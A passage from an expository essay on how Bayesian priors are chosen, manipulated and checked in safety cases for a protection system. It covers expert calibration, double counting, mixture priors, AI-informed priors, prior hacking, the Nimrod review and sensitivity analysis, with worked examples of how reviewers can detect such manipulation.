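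T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/qₖ).

An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, sets the weight to zero if the accuracy is below a cut-off, and averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

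Most experts do badly on accuracy, even when they are established specialists answering questions about their own subjects. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies and found that only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covered 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters would fail a test of calibration at the 5% level.

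Some experts who fail the calibration test may have been unlucky in the questions. The usual test treats the questions as independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can push many answers in the same direction. In simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

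This weakens the evidence against experts but doesn't remove it. If the questions were related enough to halve their effective number, a score of 0.005 would rise to about 0.09, which is no longer strong evidence of poor calibration. A score of 0.0001 would rise only to about 0.014. The worst-scoring third of experts would still look badly calibrated.

Miscalibration can decide the outcome of a safety case. An expert whose beliefs match Beta(1, 2000) would give a 5th percentile for p of about 1 in 39,000, a median of 1 in 2,900 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 670. If the expert is overconfident and the 95th percentile should have been 1 in 300, the prior should be roughly Beta(1, 900), and the posterior confidence after 1,000 clean tests is 85% instead of 95%.

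Cooke and colleagues compared Cooke's performance weights with equal weights on calibration questions that the analysts had held back, scoring each by accuracy multiplied by information. The performance weights scored higher in 42 of the 49 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to an earlier comparison of this sort because it judged the weights by the same product used to set them. That objection applies here as well. On accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better on the held-back questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, so the performance weights won by giving narrower distributions. A regulator worried about overconfidence has less reason than a forecaster to value narrower distributions.

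Williams and colleagues compared both methods using three experts and ten calibration questions for a clinical trial on diagnosing motor neurone disease. SHELF did best on two of three scores and Cooke's method on the third, but with so few experts the ranking means little. Cooke's method excluded Expert 1, who would have had the largest weight of the three without the four questions that asked for a number of cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. Failure probabilities in safety cases are far smaller than 1 in 100, so an assessor should expect experts to have trouble with small proportions there too. SHELF also has a weakness, because its distributions tended to be narrower than the others and Williams and colleagues could not tell whether discussion had made the experts better informed or only more confident.

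Experts can also test a prior before anyone uses it, by looking at what it predicts. Beta(1, 2000) implies a two-in-three chance that the system passes its first 1,000 tests, which engineers may find easier to judge than a density curve. *The Prior*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a panel of social workers, lawyers and judges who built an index to predict when a court would find child neglect. The organisers generated fictitious cases, and the panel argued about them and revised the index. The post describes this, in retrospect, as a sensible but expensive way to build a prior, costing $20,000 or more.

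### Double counting

The same post mentions the risk of double counting in such exercises. Some analysts wanted to improve the finished index by fitting it to the scores the panel had given the fictitious cases. The author objected that the experts had already used those scores when they revised the index. In a Bayesian estimate, double counting means using the same evidence in both the prior and the likelihood.

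The crudest form of double counting is easy to spot. An assessor sees a log of 1,000 clean tests, adopts Beta(1, 1001) because the system is evidently reliable, and then updates this prior with the same log. The confidence rises from 63% to 86.5% without any new evidence. Using the log a third time would raise it to 95%.

Repeated use of the same evidence is harder to see in a real safety case. Experts who followed the test campaign may have the clean results in mind when they state their quartiles. A verification report may credit the developers with "extensive testing" that the statistician counts again. Evidence can also enter the prior twice, for example if a supplier's record is in an industry database and is also why the experts trust the supplier. Asking the experts before testing starts prevents the first kind of overlap. For the others, the owner can list each piece of evidence and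 where it enters the calculation.

### Robust mixture priors

Even a carefully chosen informative prior may be wrong. Statisticians who reuse control data from old clinical trials often guard against this with a robust mixture prior, which combines an informative distribution with a vague one. *From priors to performance* contrasts the mixture, whose weights are updated by the data, with the ordinary power prior, whose factor a₀ stays fixed. If the new data contradict the informative part of the mixture, weight moves to the vague part.

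The protection system's owner might propose a half-and-half mixture of Beta(1, 2000) and the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), as a compromise between an optimist and someone who claims to know nothing. After 1,000 clean tests, the weight on Beta(1, 2000) rises from 50% to 99.85%. A Beta(1, b) prior gives n clean tests a probability of b/(b + n), which for 1,000 tests is 2/3 under Beta(1, 2000) and 1/1,001 under the uniform prior. The tests therefore multiply the odds in favour of Beta(1, 2000) by 667.

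The posterior confidence is 94.98%, compared with 95.03% for Beta(1, 2000) alone. The system now narrowly fails, but four more clean tests would be enough for it to pass. The mixture requires 1,004 clean tests in total, compared with 995 for the optimistic prior alone, so the apparent compromise adds nine tests.

Changing the prior weights hardly helps. Even if the owner puts 90% of the prior weight on the uniform part, the optimistic part ends up with 98.7% of the posterior weight. For the two parts to end up with equal weight, the optimistic part would have to start with only 0.15%.

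The uniform part ends up with so little weight because it spreads its probability over values of p that the tests rule out. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns against making the vague part too vague because of a related problem, Lindley's paradox. A distribution spread widely enough gives any particular result a low probability, so the data can favour the informative part even when they conflict with it. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) recommends choosing the weight and width of the vague part together.

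Failures shift the weights slowly. After three failures in 1,000 tests, the optimistic half still has 96% of the weight, and the uniform half overtakes it only after six. That is too late to matter, because three failures already reduce the confidence to about 35% under Beta(1, 2000) alone. The mixture protects against conflict between prior and data, and a log with no failures doesn't conflict with the optimistic prior.

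A more useful sceptical half would contain values of p that are unacceptable but could easily have produced the clean log. If the owner puts that half of the prior on a failure probability of exactly 1 in 500, the confidence after 1,000 clean tests is 79%. The sceptical half now makes a real difference, but the owner must justify it as carefully as the optimistic half.

### Priors built from AI predictions

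A newer source of prior information is a machine-learning model that predicts unmeasured outcomes. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (O'Hagan and Ročková, 2025) builds priors from such predictions. Roughly, the analyst adds the predicted outcomes to the real data as imaginary observations and chooses their total weight.

Systematic errors in the predictions bias the estimate. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, derive the size of this bias. When the quantity of interest is an average and the predictions have γ times the weight of the real data, the estimate moves towards the predicted average by a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of the gap between the predicted and true averages. With equal weights (γ = 1), half of the model's error ends up in the estimate.

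They propose correcting the predictions before use by comparing some of them with known outcomes. Their default correction, quantile mapping, keeps the predictions in the same order but changes their values so that their distribution matches that of the real outcomes. For example, if the median prediction is 8 and the median real outcome is 6, the correction changes 8 to 6.

In one experiment, Choi and O'Hagan used data on 61,150 yeast DNA sequences and a model that predicts how strongly each one activates a gene. They treated 250 to 1,000 of the sequences as measured, used predictions for the rest, and estimated the 25th percentile of the activity levels. With equal weights and no correction, the 90% intervals almost never contained the true value. After the correction, they contained it about 90% of the time.

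In a second experiment, on age and income in California, the uncorrected intervals became less reliable as the real sample grew. The weight of the predictions grew with the sample, so the intervals narrowed around a value that was still wrong.

The correction needs real outcomes, so double counting is a risk again. Choi and O'Hagan's theory covers the case where one set of observations corrects the predictions and another updates the prior. In practice, they recommend resampling the full set of real outcomes for the correction, because splitting the data wastes some of it. Their intervals performed well in the experiments. They acknowledge that a badly chosen correction can produce biased or overconfident conclusions, and ask for transparent reporting in high-stakes uses.

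Rare failures would be a hard case for this method. Suppose an AI model predicts the results of 1,000 further tests of the protection system and expects a few failures. The owner corrects the predictions by quantile mapping against the real log, which contains only successes. Since the corrected predictions must match the distribution of the real outcomes, every predicted failure becomes a success. If the owner then counts the corrected predictions as 1,000 clean tests, the confidence rises from 63% to 86.5%, as it would if the owner had counted the real log twice.

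## Whether a prior can be chosen to reach a wanted conclusion

The four priors compared earlier gave confidences of 27%, 63%, 84% and 95% after the same 1,000 clean tests. Suppose the owner of the protection system calculated all four and included only the 95% figure in the safety case. This would mislead the regulator because the owner picked the prior for its result, even though the arithmetic would be correct, the test log genuine and the prior not obviously absurd.

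Prior hacking means choosing or adjusting a prior because it yields a wanted conclusion rather than because evidence supports it. It can't be detected from the prior alone. For example, two owners may both submit Beta(1, 2000), one because comparable systems have a good record and the other because 2,000 is the first round number that passes.

### Hacking, correcting and adjusting without noticing

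Changing a prior after seeing the result is sometimes honest. Suppose the engineers agreed on Beta(1, 2000) but the analyst typed Beta(1, 200). The confidence comes out at 70%, the owner looks for a mistake, and the analyst finds it. The correction is legitimate because the written record of the engineers' meeting shows 2,000. But if the analyst had typed 20,000, the confidence would have been almost 100%, and the owner might never have looked. If people search for mistakes only after unwelcome results, even honest corrections bias the results toward the conclusion they want.

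People can also adjust a prior without noticing. For example, an expert who knows that the log is clean may sincerely state a lower median for p than she would have before learning this. She isn't hacking the prior, because she didn't choose it to reach the conclusion, but it is no more reliable than a hacked one. A reviewer should therefore ask what evidence supports the prior, since investigating motives achieves little.

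P-hacking and selective reporting can also distort a Bayesian estimate, even when its prior is sound. In p-hacking, a researcher tries several analyses of the data and reports one that crosses the threshold for statistical significance. In selective reporting, the researcher leaves out inconvenient data.

The case is harder when an expert rejects the result. Suppose the first analysis used a Beta(2, 18) prior and gave 27% confidence that the system meets the bound. An experienced engineer calls this impossible, saying that nobody who knows how the company builds such systems could think this one will probably miss the bound. The statistician then switches to a Beta(1, 2000) prior, and the system passes.

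The engineer may be right. A strange result often shows that the prior omitted something people knew, as with the flat prior that gave a 90% probability that attractive parents have more daughters. But the engineer objected because of the result, and probably would not have objected to 99%. The objection is a good reason to reconsider the prior, but it isn't a basis for choosing a new one. To justify a new prior, the engineer must name evidence that was already relevant before the tests, such as the record of the supplier's earlier systems, and the statistician must accept whatever prior that evidence supports. If it supports Beta(1, 900), the confidence is 85% and the system still fails. Changing the prior again to Beta(1, 2000) because the engineer is still unhappy would be prior hacking.

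Some doubt remains even if the statistician stops at Beta(1, 900), because the engineer had seen the clean log, which may have influenced the new prior. The owner should at least report both results and explain the change. Recording the prior before the tests would have avoided the problem.

### Solving backwards for the prior

Finding a prior that gives a wanted answer takes no trial and error. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so dividing by the likelihood recovers the prior:

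prior(p) ∝ wanted posterior(p) ÷ likelihood(p)

For the protection system, the owner needs a posterior that puts 95% of its probability below 0.001. Beta(1, 2995) does this, and its density is proportional to (1 − p)²⁹⁹⁴. The likelihood of 1,000 clean tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Dividing the posterior density by this likelihood gives (1 − p)¹⁹⁹⁴, the shape of a Beta(1, 1995) prior. Any Beta(1, b) prior with b of at least 1,995 meets the requirement, and any with a smaller whole number does not.

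The method requires the likelihood to be nonzero wherever the wanted posterior has weight. If the system has failed even once, no prior can lead to the conclusion that it never fails. The quotient must also have a finite total, so that the owner can scale it to add up to one. Nobody can reach a Beta(1, 500) posterior from 1,000 clean tests, because dividing that posterior by the likelihood gives a quotient proportional to (1 − p)⁻⁵⁰¹, and the area under that curve is infinite near p = 1. This posterior is less certain than the data warrant, since a uniform prior would produce it after about half the tests. The second condition therefore rarely hinders an owner, who wants to be more certain than the data allow.

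Aw and Sidajaya (2026), in *Schrödinger Bridges via the Hacking of Bayesian Priors*, prove a more general version. A hacker has a fixed belief and wants it to look like the result of a Bayesian update. There are finitely many hypotheses and possible observations, and the hacker may be unsure which observation occurred. A suitable prior exists for every fixed belief and every body of evidence if and only if each hypothesis gives each observation a nonzero probability. Simple division no longer finds this prior when the observation is uncertain, but they give an algorithm that starts from an arbitrary prior and rescales it repeatedly until it produces the belief.

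Their simulations suggest that hacking is easier when the evidence preserves less information about the hypotheses. In the extreme case, the evidence carries no information, and the hacker only has to adopt the wanted conclusion as the prior. A clean test log comes close to this extreme for very reliable systems, because nearly all of them would pass.

Aw and Sidajaya also show that a hacker can get the same result by changing the model of how the evidence arises. They compare a patient who remembers hidden evidence of never having been ill with one who decides that doctors can't be trusted. The owner of the protection system could keep the uniform prior and argue that each test exercised the system three times, so the log contains 3,000 clean demands. This gives a Beta(1, 3001) posterior and a confidence of 95%. Counting the tests correctly but starting from Beta(1, 2001) gives the same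 posterior. A regulator who prescribes the prior must therefore also check how the owner counts the tests.

### Priors that look sceptical

An owner who worries that Beta(1, 1995) looks too optimistic can find something more modest. This prior gives 86% confidence in the claim before any testing, and a regulator may well ask where that comes from. Suppose the owner instead gives the claim a prior probability of only 1.1%. The owner spreads this 1.1% evenly over the values of p up to 0.001 and the other 98.9% evenly over the values above. After 1,000 clean tests,

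confidence = (0.011 × 0.632) ÷ (0.011 × 0.632 + 0.989 × 0.000367) ≈ 95%.

The two decimals after the prior weights are the average probabilities of a clean log on each side of the bound. The system passes, and the owner can say that the assessment started with a 99% probability that the claim was false.

As in the half-and-half mixture, the sceptical part of the prior has little effect because the tests rule out most of the values it covers. The uniform prior is almost identical, with 0.1% of its probability below the bound instead of 1.1%, but it gives 63% confidence. A change of one percentage point in the prior therefore changes the confidence by 32 points.

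A reviewer could spot this prior from its shape, because its density drops by a factor of eleven exactly at the bound the owner wants to meet. No engineering evidence would produce such a step. But a smooth prior can also have most of its probability above the bound on values that the tests will rule out. It is therefore useful for a reviewer to check how much probability the prior gives to failure probabilities just above the bound, between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 300.

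### Honest uses of the backward calculation

The statistician I. J. Good proposed reversing Bayes' rule in 1950 as a way to test beliefs. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) describes his example, an experiment on extra-sensory perception in which a person guesses random digits from 0 to 9. If the ability would make every guess correct, then 20 correct guesses in a row are 10²⁰ times as probable with the ability as without it. Anyone who still thinks the ability less likely than not must have started with odds below 1 in 10²⁰. After three correct guesses, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. Believers and sceptics who could never agree on a prior can use this method to see which priors they would each have to defend.

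Some statisticians object that the reversal lets people cheat by choosing a prior to get the posterior they want. Held and colleagues reply that cheating isn't inevitable. It depends on what the analyst does with the result. Suppose an owner finds that b must be at least 1,995. Presenting Beta(1, 2000) as the engineers' opinion would be cheating, but the owner could instead publish that figure and ask the regulator whether the evidence supports it. This would disclose the tipping point, the prior at which the decision changes.

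### When the data expose the choice

Data can sometimes show that a prior was wrong. Prior-data conflict occurs when the data would have been very improbable if the prior were right. To measure it, the analyst uses the prior to predict the data and calculates the chance of a result at least as surprising as the one that occurred.

Held and colleagues apply such a check to seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. They leave out one trial at a time, construct a prior from the other six, and compare its prediction with the omitted trial's result. For the large RECOVERY trial, the prior mean for the logarithm of the odds ratio for death is −0.26, and the trial's own estimate is −0.53. After allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers, they find a gap this large would arise 22% of the time, which is no cause for concern. The smallest probability for any of the seven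 trials is 5%.

The check works well against an owner who tries to explain away many failures. Suppose the protection system fails 5 times in 1,000 tests. With the uniform prior, confidence that p is at most 0.001 is about 0.06%. A Beta(1, b) prior becomes Beta(6, b + 995), which reaches 95% only if b is about 9,500. An assessor with that prior expects roughly one failure in every 9,500 demands. The chance of five or more in 1,000 tests is about

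(1,000 ÷ 10,500)⁵ ≈ 1 in 130,000.

A reviewer who sees this number can reasonably conclude that the prior was wrong, whatever the owner's motives. With fewer failures, the warning is weaker:

| Failures in 1,000 tests | b needed for 95% confidence | Chance of at least that many failures under that prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,740 | 21% |
| 2 | about 5,290 | 2.5% |
| 3 | about 6,750 | 0.2% |
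| 5 | about 9,510 | 0.0008% |

An owner who switches to a Beta(1, 3740) prior after a single failure gets a pass, and a reviewer could not detect the switch from the data. After two failures, a reviewer who is suspicious of any result with a probability below 5% under the prior would notice.

The check is useless against an optimistic prior when the log shows no failures. Beta(1, 2000) gives the clean log a 67% chance, so the log is what someone with that prior would expect. If the owner exaggerated much further and chose Beta(1, 1000000), the clean log would have a 99.9% chance, and the prior would agree with the data even better.

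Pessimistic priors do poorly on the same check. The probability of a log with no failures is only 0.1% under the uniform prior and 0.03% under Beta(2, 18). A reviewer who used the check to choose among priors would discard the pessimistic ones and keep the most optimistic. When there are no failures, passing the check should therefore count as almost no evidence for an owner's prior.

### Selecting the data instead

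Most published warnings about "hacking" Bayesian results concern the data rather than the prior. *Posterior-Hacking* (Simonsohn, 2014) revisited an experiment that Simonsohn and two colleagues had rigged to show how easily researchers can produce evidence for a false claim. They checked the results while collecting data, dropped one experimental condition and picked a convenient control variable, and so "found" that listening to the song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students 1.4 years younger. When Simonsohn analyzed the same selected data with Bayesian methods, the interval supported this absurd effect about as strongly as the classical interval did.

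He also simulated researchers who would use any of four tricks: collecting more data if the first results were disappointing, choosing among three outcome measures, dropping a condition, and dropping outliers. When there was no real effect, they still got a p-value below 0.01 in 20.1% of cases and a Bayes factor above 3 in 20.8%. A Bayes factor above 3 means that the data are more than three times as probable with an effect as without one. The simulations show that switching to Bayesian methods does not protect against selected data, but they did not measure how often researchers tamper with priors.

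*Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (Giordano, 2025) gives an example in which a dishonest assistant repeats an experiment until a measurement lands close to 20, then reports only that measurement. A statistician who doesn't know this will conclude that the true value is close to 20. But the assistant would have reported a number near 20 whatever the true value was, so the correct likelihood is flat and the posterior should equal the prior. Giordano deliberately uses a prior so vague that it has almost no effect, so the error comes from the statistician's likelihood.

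The owner of the protection system could do the same by restarting the count after every failure and submitting only the first unbroken run of 1,000 clean tests. A system that fails once in 200 demands, five times as often as the claim allows, would need about 30,000 tests on average to produce such a run, which takes three weeks at one test a minute. With the uniform prior, the regulator would calculate 63% confidence from the submitted run. The right figure is 0.1%, the same as before testing, because every system that sometimes works would eventually produce such a run.

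The owner is at fault for hiding the earlier tests, and this isn't excused by the principle, often cited by Bayesians, that it doesn't matter when an experimenter decides to stop. Giordano points out that the principle, as its classic defenders stated it, concerns stopping rules that are sure to be met eventually, with all the data reported. If the owner submitted the full log, including the failures, Bayes' rule would give the right answer no matter when the tests ended.

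In *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) list 34 choices that researchers can exploit, such as how to treat outliers and when to stop collecting data. They wrote the list for significance testing, so it omits the prior, but they remark that a Bayesian version would have to add it. This supports the view that the prior is another free choice, but not the view that researchers abuse it.

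### Whether people hack priors

There is little evidence that people choose priors to reach a conclusion they want. When a reader asked Andrew Gelman for clear examples of scientists who had rigged a prior, he couldn't recall any. He said this might only be because few people use Bayesian methods. But he also thought a rigged prior would be harder to get away with than, say, a convenient rule for excluding data, because an author has to state the prior openly.

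Other readers doubted that everyone would see the prior. One said that it is almost impossible to publish a prior in a medical journal, and another that popular software makes it hard to work out which priors a complicated model uses. A third wrote that his colleagues in the economics department of a large firm joked about torturing the prior until it "works". They reported every technical decision, but at the end of the memo and in the smallest font. His account is the most direct testimony among these, but it comes from an anonymous comment that nobody has checked. Another reader thought that most people who fail to justify their priors are lazy rather than dishonest, and use priors that are convenient or that others have used.

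The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that hacking is rare. When the test log is clean, a hacked prior agrees with the data, so nobody would find it by looking at the numbers. Gelman's argument about visibility is stronger. It applies well to a safety case that states Beta(1, 2000) on its first page, but less well when the prior is several steps removed from the claim. For example, a discount factor on an earlier version's test results can decide whether a system passes, but few readers would recognise it as a statement about how reliable the new version is.

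Even when a prior is visible, a reader who checks only the estimate can mistake a loaded prior for a cautious one. Gelman discussed a trial in Jamaica in which a programme for young children appeared to raise their later earnings by 42%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 82%. He imagined someone deliberately favouring the programme by choosing a prior centred on 20%, with a standard deviation of 10%. He noted that this would in some ways improve on a flat prior, because it would pull down the implausibly large estimate. The estimate does fall, to about 24%, but the probability that the programme has any benefit rises from 98% with a flat prior to 99.7%, because the loaded prior already put that probability at 98% before the trial.

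Gelman's remedy is to require analysts to record how they chose the prior and to justify it, just as journals require a description of the experiment. He also warned that published studies often overestimate effects, so a prior based on them can be badly wrong even if no one manipulated it.

### Who writes the safety case

Safety cases give people a stronger motive to choose a prior that favours the conclusion they want than most research does, because the organisation that wants to operate the system usually writes the argument. It has often spent years and a lot of money on the system before anyone calculates a posterior.

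The temptation to choose a prior for its conclusion also depends on how long the missing tests would take. With a uniform prior and 1,000 clean tests, the owner can run the remaining 1,994 in a day and a half, so manipulating the prior would be foolish. For a bound of 1 in 10 million, the equivalent missing tests would take 38 years, so changing the prior is far easier than running them.

This matters even when the owner is honest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. One problem she identifies, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is confirmation bias, where people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free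 of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, dismiss some objections to the method but consider this one credible.

In a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that safety cases also draw regulators into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why engineers who assess civil aviation designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the same list added that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it.

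These replies are experienced engineers' impressions, not measurements. They make it doubtful that safety cases are worse than other forms of certification, but an owner who chooses a prior has an interest in the outcome whatever the form of certification. The same contributor did see bias where a standard sets weak requirements, giving the example of software that a company wants to reuse because it is "proven in use". An owner would make much the same argument for an informative prior based on past operation.

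The standard example of a safety case that assumed its conclusion is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The government commissioned an independent investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that a better one would have prevented the loss.

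The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, *Piper 25* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), he said the exercise had produced a large amount of paper stating that the aircraft was safe when it clearly was not.

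In the Nimrod case, the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" worked much like an informative prior that nobody wrote down, although the failure was not statistical and, as far as the published findings show, nobody manipulated a prior. Thirty years of flying was evidence, but a careful assessor would have asked how much it could show about a rare fire. The people who prepared the safety case let it settle the question, so they had little reason to search for hazards that might have changed their minds.

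Independent review didn't correct the mistake. According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*The Nimrod Review*), BAE Systems drew up the case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* summarises the criticism that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked intelligent questions, and that the ministry had outsourced the thinking as well as the writing of the document.

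Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to manage risk, not assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected this one. Renaming safety cases would have helped less than having a reviewer ask a system's owner what justifies a Beta(1, 2000) prior, which makes the claim 86% probable before the first test, and which other priors the analysts tried.

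## Sensitivity analysis and what its publication reveals

An owner who shows the regulator only the Beta(1, 2000) prior leaves open whether the 95% would hold under a slightly different prior. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst recomputes the result under other reasonable priors or models to see how much it changes. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the wider field, robust Bayesian analysis, as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

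Even convinced subjectivists see the need for sensitivity analysis. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, quote Bruno de Finetti, who thought that any opinion is only vaguely acceptable, and that one should therefore also check what happens when the initial opinion changes within a reasonable neighbourhood. He left open how large that neighbourhood should be, and most of the trouble with sensitivity analysis comes from that question.

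### A few other priors, small changes, whole classes

The simplest sensitivity analysis is to try a few other priors. The earlier comparison of four priors did this and gave confidences from 27% to 95% after the same 1,000 clean tests, which is enough to show that the conclusion is fragile. But if all four had given similar confidences, a fifth prior might still have given a different one.

Local analysis measures how fast the result changes when the prior changes slightly. Near Beta(1, 2000), each imaginary test that the owner removes from b lowers the posterior confidence by about 0.005 percentage points. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017) explains that such a rate also approximates the effect of larger changes, but only within a region where the result changes roughly linearly. For the protection system, that region is small. The rate predicts that lowering b from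 2,000 to 1,000 reduces the confidence to 90%, but the correct figure is 86.5%. For the uniform prior, it predicts 85%, but the correct figure is 63%.

Global analysis looks for the lowest and highest results over a whole class of priors, but the analyst doesn't have to try every prior. *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models* (2013) says the usual method is to work out which extreme priors in the class give the most distant results. The paper calls the global approach desirable but impractical for hierarchical models, in which some priors have parameters with priors of their own, and says that analysts use local methods there instead. But with one unknown failure probability, a global analysis takes a few lines of arithmetic.

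### Letting a tenth of the prior be anything

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied a class for analysts who trust their prior mostly but not entirely. Every prior in the class has the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × q,

where ε is the share of the prior that might be wrong and q is the distribution that replaces it. In the most permissive version, q can be any distribution at all.

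Suppose the owner starts from Beta(1, 2000) and admits that a tenth of it might be wrong. Under the base prior, the clean log has probability 2/3, and 95.03% of that comes from values of p that meet the bound. The base part therefore contributes 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.600 to the log's total probability, of which 0.570 supports the claim.

To get the lowest confidence, the analyst must put the other tenth where it does most damage. It should violate the bound and still explain the clean log as well as possible, which means a failure probability just above 0.001. Such a system passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.368, so

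lowest confidence = 0.570 ÷ (0.600 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 89.5%.

The highest confidence comes from putting the tenth on a system that never fails and so is certain to pass:

highest confidence = (0.570 + 0.1) ÷ (0.600 + 0.1) ≈ 95.7%.

The confidence ranges from roughly 90% to 96%, and the system fails at the lower end. The base prior passes so narrowly that the confidence drops below 95% once about 0.05% of the prior, far less than a tenth, sits just above the bound.

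An owner could reasonably object that nobody believes in a lump of probability at 0.00101. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality Preserving Contaminations*, addresses this by requiring the contaminated prior to have a single peak, in the same place as the base prior's. Beta(1, 2000) peaks at zero, so the contaminated density can never rise as p increases. The worst prior is then the base prior with a flat section from about 0.00085 to 0.0015, and it gives 91%. The restriction raises the worst-case figure by less than two percentage points, because an ordinary-looking prior can lower the result nearly as much as the lump does.

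Sivaganesan gets a similar result in a reliability example. Five electronic components last a total of 6,500 hours, and the prior for their mean lifetime peaks at 1,000 hours. With ε = 0.1, the probability that the mean lifetime exceeds 800 hours lies between 91% and 96%.

The width of the range also depends on whether the data agree with the base prior. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, the posterior probability of a 95% interval varies only from 94.5% to 95.1% when the observation is close to what the prior predicted, but from 86% to 96% when it is far from that prediction. Similarly, a single failure in the protection system's 1,000 tests would move the range to 68–83% and more than double its width.

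### Strengthening and weakening the whole prior

In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) change the whole prior at once by raising its density to a power α. This weakens the prior if α is below one and strengthens it if α is above one. For example, a Beta(1, b) prior becomes Beta(1, α(b − 1) + 1).

With α = 0.5, Beta(1, 2000) becomes Beta(1, 1000.5), and the confidence after 1,000 clean tests is 86.5%. With α = 2, it becomes Beta(1, 3999), and the confidence is 99.3%. Here α works like the discount factor that the power prior applies to old test results, except that the analyst varies it to see how the confidence changes.

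The analyst can scale the likelihood in the same way, which roughly corresponds to having fewer or more observations. Halving the weight of the 1,000 tests gives 91.8% and doubling it gives 98.2%. The result is therefore more sensitive to the prior than to the tests. Kallioinen and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that the data are weak relative to the prior. In their example, which resembles a safety case, a researcher expects an event about once in 1,000 observations, makes 100 observations and never sees it. If the result is sensitive to both the prior and the data, they suspect prior-data conflict.

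The method is mainly meant for complicated models, where calculating one posterior can take hours. To estimate the effect of a scaled prior, the software reweights the large sample it has already drawn from the original posterior instead of fitting the model again. Each sampled value gets a weight equal to its prior density raised to the power α − 1. The software gives a warning when a measure of how far the posterior moves reaches 0.05.

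Kallioinen and colleagues applied this to a published model of COVID-19 deaths in 14 countries. The expected deaths were clearly sensitive to the prior for how much the virus's initial rate of spread varied between countries. The sensitivity was greatest in Germany, where the prior and the data seemed to conflict. They concluded that the justification for this prior needed careful thought.

The absence of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning. One analysis of children with ear infections used a deliberately unreasonable prior for the variation between children. The method flagged that parameter but gave no warning about the treatment effects, even though their estimates differed from those under the reasonable priors.

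### Why the two ranges differ

Contamination gave a range of 89.5% to 95.7%, and power-scaling gave 86.5% to 99.3%. Both ranges are correct, but they measure sensitivity to different changes in the same prior. The difference is easiest to see in how much prior probability each method allows above the bound.

Beta(1, 2000) puts 13.5% of its probability on unacceptable systems. Contamination keeps nine tenths of the base prior, so this figure can only vary between 12% and 22%. Power-scaling changes the whole prior, so the figure can vary between 2% and 37%. Power-scaling reaches higher confidence than contamination because squaring the prior removes most of the probability on unacceptable systems.

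Contamination can place probability where it most lowers the confidence, while power-scaling keeps the general shape of the prior. For a Beta(1, b) prior, the first parameter stays at one for every α, so power-scaling cannot show how much a single imaginary failure would lower the confidence. The prior becomes uniform as α approaches zero, so the confidence never drops below 63%, whereas a Beta(2, 18) prior gives 27%.

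*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists several of the many other classes statisticians have proposed, along with Berger's criteria for choosing one. The class should be easy to state and interpret, easy to compute with, extensible to problems with many unknowns, and large enough to reflect the real uncertainty about the prior. These criteria can conflict. A density-ratio class, for example, lets the analyst multiply the prior density at any value of p by up to a fixed factor. With a factor of two, the confidence for the protection system ranges from 90.5% to 97.5%. This range is easy to calculate, but it is hard to say what evidence would justify a factor of two rather than five.

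### Sceptics and enthusiasts

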